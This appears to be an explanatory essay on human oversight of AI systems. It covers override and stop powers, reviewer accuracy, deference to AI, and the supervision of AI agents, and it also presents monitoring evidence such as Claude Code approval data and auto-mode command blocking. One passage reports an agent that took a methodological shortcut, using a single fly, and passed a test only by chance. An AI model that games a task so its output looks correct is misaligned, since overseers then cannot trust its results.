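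Professional experience does not guarantee effort either. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a description of an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer system or none. Seeing a system fail may keep people checking, as it did in the simulated plant.

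An overseer has to judge both the system's confidence and her own. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that people often trust an AI more when it reports high confidence, even if the AI is inaccurate. They argue that, to be useful, a system must report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. If it reports 95% confidence in everything, its ratings don't help the overseer find errors. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no significant benefit from showing the system's confidence.

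*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews evidence that using a language model can improve what people produce while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. Using one also narrows the usual difference in confidence between more and less competent people, which is another reason not to choose the most self-assured candidate.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. In Benk and Miller's experiment, they were associated with the largest drop in the standard of evidence. These results could all hold if explanations mainly make people more willing to agree with the system. That would raise average performance when the system is usually right, but make its occasional errors harder to catch. The 2026 finding is also only a correlation, and studies that included explanations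 may have differed in other ways.

The graders in the workshops described earlier did not have time to check everything. Benk and Miller's groups chose their own pace, so the experiment can't show how many errors the faster groups would have avoided with more time. An employer could test the effect of time by giving the same reviewers the same cases under different time limits. This would show roughly how many more errors they miss when their caseload rises, which is more useful than a promise of "adequate" time.

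### Does a second reviewer help?

The effect of using two reviewers depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose both have the same hit and false alarm rates as the overseer in the first example, and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 20 | Right outputs rejected, of 980 | Interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| Either of two can reject | 16.8 | 95.6 | 15% |
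| Both must reject | 7.2 | 2.5 | 75% |

The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches works like the second row, because either reviewer can block action by refusing to confirm the match. That makes sense if arresting the wrong person is worse than rejecting a correct match. Requiring both reviewers to reject suits settings where needless interruptions do the most harm, but it catches fewer errors than one reviewer working alone.

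The two reviewers' mistakes are probably not independent. Both see the same output and perhaps the same persuasive citation, so they will often miss the same errors. If they always did, the second reviewer would add expense without catching anything more. Each may also leave the checking to the other, as in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example.

The economist Alex Moehring told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. They can therefore mistake agreement for independent confirmation. He suggests training AI tools to focus on information the person isn't already using. An employer could apply the same idea to a second reviewer by hiding the first reviewer's answer and providing different evidence, such as a patient's earlier scans.

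*AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, reports that overseers often disagree about the correct answer. When two overseers disagree, someone else has to break the tie, and that person may be no better able to tell which answer is right.

### Should people promise to defer?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks overseers should step aside in some situations. In *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), he argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They therefore trust themselves and ignore the AI just when its advice would help them most. Asking them to judge when to override the AI doesn't solve this, because they make that judgment badly.

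Himmelreich's remedy is for decision makers to commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they won't, he argues, other people are permitted to make the commitment for them. A hospital might, for example, remove the override button for a certain type of scan.

The hotel reviews support his argument. People using the AI scored 69%, and would have scored 73% by always accepting its answer. The overseer in the first example would also have left fewer errors by never intervening. But a promise never to intervene would have cut accuracy on the bird photographs from 90% to 73%. His argument needs evidence that the AI alone does better than the person and AI together on the task in question, not just evidence that people misjudge difficulty.

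Bias is a harder problem because a system can be accurate and still unfair. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, the generic hiring model scored 91.3% for accuracy and the fair one 84.5%, though the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants. An employer that looked only at those scores would choose the generic model, which discriminated against women. Human oversight did not prevent that discrimination either. The systemic layer of oversight therefore has to test a system for bias before anyone commits to following it.

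A commitment to defer can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Suppose a hospital shows that its software reads head scans better than its radiologists do, then buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images. The hospital can no longer rely on the old comparison to decide whom to trust. A radiologist who had promised to defer would have to follow the software even if she noticed strange results. Himmelreich could reply that she may not notice, or may see problems that aren't there. That is a reason to agree beforehand that the promise lapses when the equipment, the patients or the software changes, and to keep checking a sample of cases against confirmed diagnoses.

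Other writers disagree about the difficult cases. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous applications. Himmelreich would expect people to get some of those wrong. Tracking whether borrowers with ambiguous applications repaid their loans would help settle this, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

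In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange considers a stronger view, that a reliable AI's output should replace a person's own reasons altogether. Lange argues that AI's opacity makes familiar objections to deferring to experts, such as the danger of uncritical trust, more serious. Himmelreich's proposal can withstand part of this objection, because an overseer can follow a rule and still think a particular output is wrong. The overseer could record her disagreement without acting on it, and the safety team could later check how often she was right.

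There are also ways to avoid choosing between deferring and overriding. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses, the few experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task tended to produce better results. This evidence is weak, because only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task this way and the result there was not statistically significant. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* draws on psychological evidence that oversight can be an illusion of control, but still regards oversight as necessary. It recommends that organisations build oversight into their structure instead of asking someone to react to each output.

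A promise to defer also affects who is responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers dealing with possible crashes could choose among six actions, or only among the four, two or one that a simulated AI had classed as safe. Such limits can prevent harm, but they weaken the link between the overseer's choices and the outcome, and may make her a scapegoat. The simulated AI never made a mistake, which can't be guaranteed of real systems. A radiologist who cannot reject the software's answer lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, so the hospital that removed her ability to override it should be held responsible for a missed haemorrhage.

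## When should an overseer be able to overrule or stop a system?

Employers can grant overseers each power over a system separately. A hospital that takes away its radiologists' power to override the software, for example, could still let them report a bad output, pass the scan to a colleague or switch the software off. The case for granting each power depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

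### What powers can an overseer hold?

| Power | Effect | Who usually holds it | Must a superior agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Records a view and changes nothing by itself | Reviewers, such as the tutors on the statistics course | No, but somebody else has to act on it |
| Escalate | Passes the case to someone with more authority or expertise | Anyone who handles individual cases | No; the recipient then decides |
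| Override | Replaces or rejects one output | The professional handling the case, such as a radiologist or hiring manager | Usually not, except in cases the employer considers risky |
| Suspend | Halts the system for some or all cases | Clinical leads, safety teams, compliance officers | Often, unless the person has stop authority |
| Change permissions | Alters what the system may do from then on | Technical staff and governance committees | Usually |

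The table is based on the examples in earlier sections and the field studies below, not on a survey of employers, so practice may differ.

Overriding a single decision and suspending a whole system deal with different kinds of failure. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* describes two failures of pricing software. In one, the software priced a textbook at $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for a penny each, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. One employee could have corrected the textbook's price, but correcting thousands of prices one at a time would have been too slow, so somebody needed to be able to stop the program.

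Changing a system's permissions has a longer-lasting effect than overruling or stopping it. For example, a hospital might let its software move urgent scans up the list but no longer let it move others down. If that decision is wrong, it affects every later patient, which is a good reason to involve a committee. An employer could let one safety officer narrow the system's permissions alone and require agreement only to widen them. Permissions matter even more for AI agents, which can act without waiting for anyone to use their output.

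### When does an override do more good than harm?

Suppose a correct override saves an amount *b* and a wrong one costs an amount *c*. If a share *p* of an overseer's overrides are correct, each override is worth on average

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the break-even share is 4/14, or about 29%. The overseer in the earlier example, who was right in about 20% of her interventions, would lose 1.2 per override on average, so the organisation would do better if she left every output alone.

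Whether she should be able to override a system depends on how much a correct override saves, as well as on her skill. If a correct override saved 20 instead of 10, the break-even share would fall to 17% and her overrides would be worth having. An employer could therefore reasonably let her override software that looks for haemorrhages but not software that sorts the hospital's post, even if she were equally good at spotting errors in both.

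The same threshold applies to a single decision. With these numbers, she should override an output whenever she thinks it has more than a 29% chance of being wrong. If she waits until she is sure, she will let through many errors that were worth correcting. But the rule works only if her estimates are reasonably accurate, and people often misjudge their own accuracy.

A good average can also hide bad overrides. Suppose a department makes 500 overrides and is right in 60% of them, well above the threshold. In 300 of those cases, which the staff understand well, they are right 90% of the time, but in the other 200 they are right only 15% of the time. With *b* at 10 and *c* at 4, the first group gains 2,580 and the second loses 380. The department should keep the power to override in the first kind of case and lose it in the second.

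Losses are harder to state in real cases. If a judge wrongly overrides a recommendation to release a defendant, the defendant is jailed, while the judge may lose nothing. An employer that calculates *c* from its own losses will set the threshold too low when wrong overrides harm outsiders, and too high when outsiders would suffer most from the errors that overrides correct.

### Should a supervisor have to agree?

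An employer worried about wrong overrides might require a supervisor to approve each one. Suppose a supervisor reviews the same 500 overrides, with *b* still at 10 and each review costing 1. The supervisor blocks 100 of the 200 wrong overrides but also 30 of the 300 right ones.

| | No sign-off | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides that take effect | 300 | 270 |
| Wrong overrides that take effect | 200 | 100 |
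| Cost of reviews | 0 | 500 |
| Net value if a wrong override costs 4 | 2,200 | 1,800 |
| Net value if a wrong override costs 10 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

This supervisor is fairly good at the job, since she stops half of the wrong overrides and only a tenth of the right ones. But requiring her sign-off still makes things worse when each wrong override causes a loss of 4. If that loss is *c*, blocking 100 wrong overrides saves 100*c*, while reviewing uses up 500 and blocking 30 right overrides loses another 300. Sign-off is therefore worthwhile only if *c* is greater than 8.

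The supervisor can review only some of the overrides. Suppose a wrong override takes 4 off the total and she reviews only the 200 overrides in cases the staff understand badly, blocking right and wrong ones at the same rates as before. The total rises to 2,310, slightly better than with no sign-off. Forbidding overrides in those cases would raise it to 2,580, but an employer may not want a rule that leaves staff unable to correct the system's obvious mistakes.

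These figures leave out how having to ask for sign-off changes what people propose. When a wrong override loses 10, sign-off gains 200, but each right override that somebody doesn't bother to propose reduces that gain by 8. Losing 25 of the 300 right overrides this way would eliminate it. Sign-off may also discourage careless overrides, and each wrong one that nobody proposes adds 6 to the gain. Which effect is larger depends on whether the people who give up are the careless ones or the busy ones. The calculation also ignores delay, which would matter a great deal for a patient with a brain haemorrhage.

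A supervisor's approval can mean very little. At Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, an algorithm sets most prices, and specialist managers can override it with a bigger discount. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how a second group of managers approves these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. These managers check whether the overall level of discounts fits each country's budget and don't consider individual prices. This may be a sensible way to control spending, but it can't distinguish good overrides from bad ones.

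### Overruling a child-protection score

The best-known field evidence on overrides is about older scoring tools, which use statistical models to rank people or products. None of the field studies below involved staff overruling a language model or an AI agent.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool in August 2016 to help staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which families an investigator should visit. The tool gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county will remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If any child's removal score is 18 or higher, the tool marks the call as a "mandatory" investigation. Staff can still decide against a visit if a supervisor approves. They don't need a supervisor's approval to investigate a low-scoring call.

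Requiring sign-off here makes sense if the worst mistake is to leave a child in danger. But an unnecessary investigation also harms a family, and the rule gives that harm less weight.

A technical fault let researchers see whether staff noticed wrong scores. Some database queries mistakenly returned zeros, so the tool showed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff made on 11,802 calls before and after the tool arrived.

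Staff sent investigators in 66% of the calls marked mandatory, and still did so in 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. They were therefore more willing to overrule a mark when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that staff had identified families who needed help, rather than just guessing what the tool should have displayed.

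De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still look up the original records, which were often correct when the score was wrong. The staff had also done the job before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well, a concern Bainbridge raised about the second generation of plant operators.

The study can't show whether the approval rule itself was a good idea. After the tool arrived, the county investigated 71% of calls that met the threshold on the recalculated scores, up from 58%. Staff may have found the score persuasive or wanted to avoid asking a supervisor. To separate these explanations, the county would have had to show some staff the same scores without the approval rule.

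A later trial of a similar tool had no such rule. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 reports to child-protection teams with or without access to a risk score. Teams with access did not have to consult the score, and they could decide as they liked. They used it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and the teams did not simply investigate more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they spent more time on what had changed recently and who was looking after the children. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

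The trial compared teams with the tool to teams without it, so it doesn't directly show that letting teams decide freely works better than a mandatory rule. By law, the trial couldn't include a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm and still concluded that people using the tool had probably done better. They reached the same conclusion about a rule forcing teams to investigate children who scored above a certain level.

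One likely reason is that the score predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care, whereas the team has to decide whether a visit would help. A family may have a high score and already be getting all the help that an investigator could arrange. The teams also had the caller's latest account, which the tool did not. Each team of about five people included at least one supervisor, who could question a decision while the team was making it. That probably takes less work than sending the case to a supervisor afterwards, though the trial did not compare the two.

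### Overruling hiring tests and bail recommendations

Hiring managers did worse when they overruled a test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

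The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or hired a red applicant while passing over either. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. This rate varied a lot between managers, so the researchers could compare managers at the same location who were choosing from similar applicants.

People hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. An increase of one standard deviation in a manager's exception rate went with 6% to 7% less time in the job. Half of these companies' recruits leave within about three months, after several weeks of paid training, so keeping them longer matters. Recruits hired by managers who made more exceptions also had no higher output per hour.

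A second comparison covered applicants whom a manager passed over one month but hired in a later one. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The equivalent gap between green and yellow applicants was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

The study is weaker because its data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, it looked as if she had overruled the test. The researchers checked cases with plenty of green applicants, where this was less likely, and got similar results. But they judged managers only by how long recruits stayed and how much they produced. Some exceptions may have corrected unfairness in the test, and the researchers would have counted these as mistakes if the recruits left early.

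Bail judges have a similar record. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrode it no more accurately than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

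This suggests giving the power to override to particular people instead of everyone with the same job title, but choosing them fairly would be hard. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned to court, so her record is incomplete, and Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the evidence for a better-performing minority comes from a sample of only 62 judges. An employer with ten overseers and few known errors would have little chance of identifying the best one.

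The same review cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, in which a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from an algorithm's advice. An employer that lets overseers override a system should therefore check who benefits from the overrides, as well as how often they are right.

### Allowing overrides only in some cases

It may be easier to predict which overrides will work than which people will make good ones. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial at a car parts seller where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A plausible explanation is that the tool had little past data on newer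 products, while the merchants could draw on their knowledge of the market.

Zalando tested the idea on a larger scale. The company predicted how each override proposed by a manager would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, which covered about 32,000 products over 15 days, it secretly blocked some of the overrides that ranked in the worse half. Profit on those products rose by an estimated 237%.

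The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. On products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38%, but overall profit did not change significantly. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though this time the increase was not statistically significant.

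The bad overrides were bad partly because managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could vary it by country. The better ones probably drew on knowledge of fashion trends that had not yet appeared in the sales data. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company should use the predicted margin to decide which overrides to allow, rather than accept or block them all.

Such a filter reviews every override, as a supervisor would, but at almost no cost, so it avoids the main expense in the sign-off calculation. It suits pricing, where the company learns within days how much it sold. It would be riskier in a hospital. If the filter relies on the same data as the diagnostic software, it will tend to block an override just when the radiologist has seen something that both programs missed. A hospital could instead use the filter to send doubtful overrides to a second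 radiologist. Three of the Zalando study's four authors worked for the company, and two weeks is too short to show whether customers came to expect bigger discounts.

### When overrides are limited

Some overseers can override a system only a limited number of times. A caseworker who moves a family from an emergency shelter into better housing uses a place that another family might need more next week. An analyst's manager may lose patience after her third request in a month.

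Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) conclude in *Budgeting Discretion* that a caseworker with a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period should use one only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping it for later. Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In half of all cases an override would gain nothing, and in the other half it would gain 10 on average. Keeping the override for the last decision is then worth 5, so she should not use it on the first decision for a gain of 4.

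How long the overseer should wait before using an override depends on how much the gains from overriding vary. If most overrides help a little and a few prevent a disaster, she should save hers for the disasters. If they all help by about the same amount, she has little reason to wait. The overall size of the gains makes no difference, because doubling every gain also doubles the value of waiting.

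Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers overrode the standard rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, and moved more families into a type of housing when places there had recently become free. This is roughly what the model predicts when gains are similar in size, but staff rotas could produce the same pattern. The researchers also had to reconstruct the standard rule from past decisions before they could identify overrides.

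In the model, the caseworker always knows how much an override would gain, so she never makes a wrong one and a limit can only do harm. A limit might help people like the hiring managers by making them save overrides for cases where they feel sure, if they are usually right when they feel sure. But a fixed quota would be dangerous if a fault affected many cases at once, because the overseer would run out of overrides when she needed them most. She would need to be able to suspend the system.

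### Stop-work authority on offshore platforms

Oil and gas companies face a similar problem when a worker on an offshore platform sees something dangerous and her boss isn't there. Since 2013, US regulations (eCFR) have required offshore operators to give everyone on site stop-work authority. Any worker has the right and responsibility to stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. She doesn't need permission, and the company's procedures must protect her from reprisals.

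People who are told to stop must obey immediately. The person in charge of the task then has to make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way, because leaving a job half finished can itself be dangerous.

Restarting is more restricted. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform can decide that the danger is over, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable. The company must make sure everyone always knows who this person is, including when the role passes to somebody else. If several platforms or rigs are working together, one person must hold that authority for all of them.

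The company must teach new workers the stop-work procedures during their induction, review them at safety meetings, and keep records of this training on site for 30 days. The stop-work provisions don't require it to count how often people stop work, so it can comply with them without knowing whether anyone uses the power. A platform where nobody has stopped work for a year may be very safe, or its workers may be afraid to speak up.

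The break-even rule helps explain why people might hold back even when stopping would be right. Suppose a stoppage costs the company 10 and a justified one prevents a loss of 1,000. The company should want workers to stop whenever the chance of an accident is above about 1%, so the policy could save money even if nearly all stoppages turned out to be unnecessary. But the worker faces different consequences. If being right gets her a little thanks, worth 1 to her, and being wrong brings irritation that is as bad as losing 4, she will wait until she is 80% sure.

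Her employer can narrow that gap by not treating a false alarm as a fault. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, makes a similar point about AI in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*. He says overseers must be able to press the "red button" without a penalty, or nobody will press it. This is a consultant's opinion, but the arithmetic supports it. For the same reason, a company should not judge people who stop systems by the share of stoppages that proved necessary, since that share may be very low even for a good overseer. Retaliation is the most serious penalty, but embarrassment may be enough to keep a junior employee quiet.

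### Should anyone be able to stop an AI system?

The offshore rules offer a model for AI in which many people can stop a system but only a few can restart it. The main argument for this is that stopping a system unnecessarily usually does less harm than stopping it too late. If a nurse wrongly stops a diagnostic program, the hospital loses some time and its radiologists read the scans unaided. If she is right but has to find a manager first, patients may come to harm while she looks. She may also be the only person who has noticed the problem.

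Limits on restarting the program make the broad right to stop it more useful. Without them, a team under pressure to clear its backlog could switch the program back on as soon as the nurse left the room. Someone who isn't responsible for the backlog has less reason to restart it right away, and a written record gives that person a reason to find out what went wrong.

However, the person who restarts the system may know less about the work than the people who stopped it. Ken Hurwitz notes in *Offshore* magazine that the supervisor of the task might seem the more logical choice to approve a restart, since the rules already make that supervisor responsible for shutting the work down safely. The regulator preferred someone with wider responsibility for the platform. A hospital using AI in radiology could face a similar choice between its head of radiology and a hospital-wide safety officer. The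 head of radiology is better placed to tell whether the software is working again but has more to gain from restarting it. The hospital could have her assess the software and let the safety officer decide whether to restart it.

A slow restart also makes each false alarm more expensive. Suppose the stoppage that cost 10 lasted an hour. If the only person who can restart the system is away until the next day, a 24-hour stoppage costs 240, and the chance of harm needed to justify it rises from about 1% to 24%. Workers who know this will hesitate to stop the system. An employer that restricts who can restart a system therefore needs a deputy on every shift and a deadline for someone to look at the problem.

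The power to stop a system is easier to abuse when more people have it. A bribed or angry employee could shut down a hospital's software at a busy time, and an attacker would need to steal only one person's password. When an offshore worker stops a job, colleagues can usually see the danger the worker points to, but an employee who stops an AI system may have only an odd-looking output as evidence. The employer can limit the damage by recording who stopped the system and letting most staff stop it only for their own department or for one type of case.

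The hardest case is a system that people can no longer manage without. A broad right to stop the system is easy to defend if radiologists still have the skill to read scans unaided, but much harder if the software controls a ventilator. In that case, the hospital should let staff switch to a safe backup instead of just turning the machine off, and it should test the backup before giving anyone that authority. If it has no backup, it shouldn't tell patients that its staff can stop the system.

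For most office uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, a pause of a few hours does little harm. Employers could let any assigned overseer stop these systems immediately and require a named manager, outside the team whose targets depend on the system, to approve the restart. A frontier developer that halts a training run also has to decide who may restart it, but with far more money and competitive pressure involved.

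## Who supervises AI agents at work?

An employer can give every assigned overseer the right to stop a system, but it often assigns no one to oversee an AI agent. An analyst who asks an agent to merge two customer databases becomes its overseer by default, because she may be the only person who knows it is running. Nobody chose her for the role, trained her or set aside time for it. She may not count as an overseer under Gaube and colleagues' definition.

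Her task is also harder than checking a single output. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who use agents delegate decisions as well as actions. The agent turns the user's goal into a plan and the plan into a series of actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. The analyst wanted one clean database, but the agent had to decide which records were duplicates and which to delete.

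When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", because the software would ask permission before consequential actions and they could stop it at any time. Passi and Singh reply that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They say a user needs knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. The first two roughly match what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the other two match causal power.

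Developers of the products examined had mostly worked on intervention and sometimes on control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. Users may then take the blame for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh's report, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing how well agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex did ordinary research tasks. They set tasks, ran the agents and then examined the outputs and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

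*Auditing* means reviewing an agent's work after it has finished. In one task, an agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare their speed when a nearby light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed the test. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

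Counting hits and misses would not reveal this failure, because the output was acceptable and only the method was wrong. With different flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer. An overseer who has to check the method as well as the result has much more to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question, which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

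*Monitoring* means checking the work while the agent is still running. The lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a simple check for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it can miss small errors. For example, some programming languages number the first video frame zero and others one. An agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong frame while the graph still looks plausible.

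*Steering* happens before the agent starts. The user can limit which files it may open, cap its spending, require approval for certain actions or explain how to do the task. The team disagreed about how much to explain. In one small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Writing out every step may also take the user longer than doing the work herself.

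This is a close study of a few cases in one laboratory, so it can't show how common such failures are. The scientists were also looking for faults, knew the subject and had reference answers. The analyst with the merged database probably has no reference answer and wants to move on to her next task, so she would be less likely to notice a shortcut.

Passi and Singh advise deployers to decide who may halt an agent, revoke its passwords and access rights, inspect its logs, demand a rerun, or challenge an output before anyone relies on it. Those people need time, training and relevant expertise, and their employer should count oversight as part of their job instead of adding it to a full workload. Deployers should also secure access to the vendor's logs before anything goes wrong. The laboratory did not test these measures, but they give employers more practical guidance than the word "authority"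 in Article 26 of the EU AI Act.

### What do experienced users do?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much broader data on how people supervise an agent. The company analysed use of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, when the default setting required users to approve each action.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
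| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that new users approve actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from approval to supervision as they gain experience.

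The figures have other possible explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain are more trusting. The default setting pushed beginners towards approval, so some of the change may come from people discovering the other options.

The data also can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 9% of its turns and its user interrupts 9% of its turns, the user may have caught every mistake or none. Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

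Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Human involvement therefore seems to fall as the work gets harder to check. An AI model judged whether a person was involved and sometimes wrongly concluded that one was, so the true figures may be lower.

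Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. Stopping to ask helps when the software can detect that it is uncertain, but it would not help with a shortcut that the software treats as a normal way to finish the task.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented. People may find a plan easier to judge than a technical command, or they may have more opinions about it.

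In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

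The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring both a human and the automated check to approve each command would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. The company gives no false alarm rate for auto mode in the experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how well auto mode distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones.

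The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on a long series of permission prompts. Auto mode removes most of these prompts and returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who approves code that agents write?

Software companies had human review long before they had agents. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. When an agent writes the change, both the person who assigned the work and a colleague can oversee it, but the colleague has to keep up with what the agents produce.

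*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The number had roughly doubled after ten months, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

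| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load had about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. The number of pull requests had tripled, and the share with no human review had risen from 11% to 32%, so roughly nine times as many received none. The company's target was based on the number of merged changes, so it did not reflect any of this.

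He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and fixes did not follow AI-authored changes unusually often. This could mean that much of the earlier human review was unnecessary or that the AI reviewers replaced it well. But these measures miss hidden defects and hard-to-maintain code, which may take years to cause trouble. The company also had an unusually large AI budget and many new projects, so other firms may see smaller gains and a different effect on review.

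Other evidence also suggests that reviewers are under pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that 77.8% of 239 survey respondents have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects. Many reviewers now use AI to cope. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This saves time, but a reviewer who looks only where an AI tool directs them may overlook errors the tool misses.

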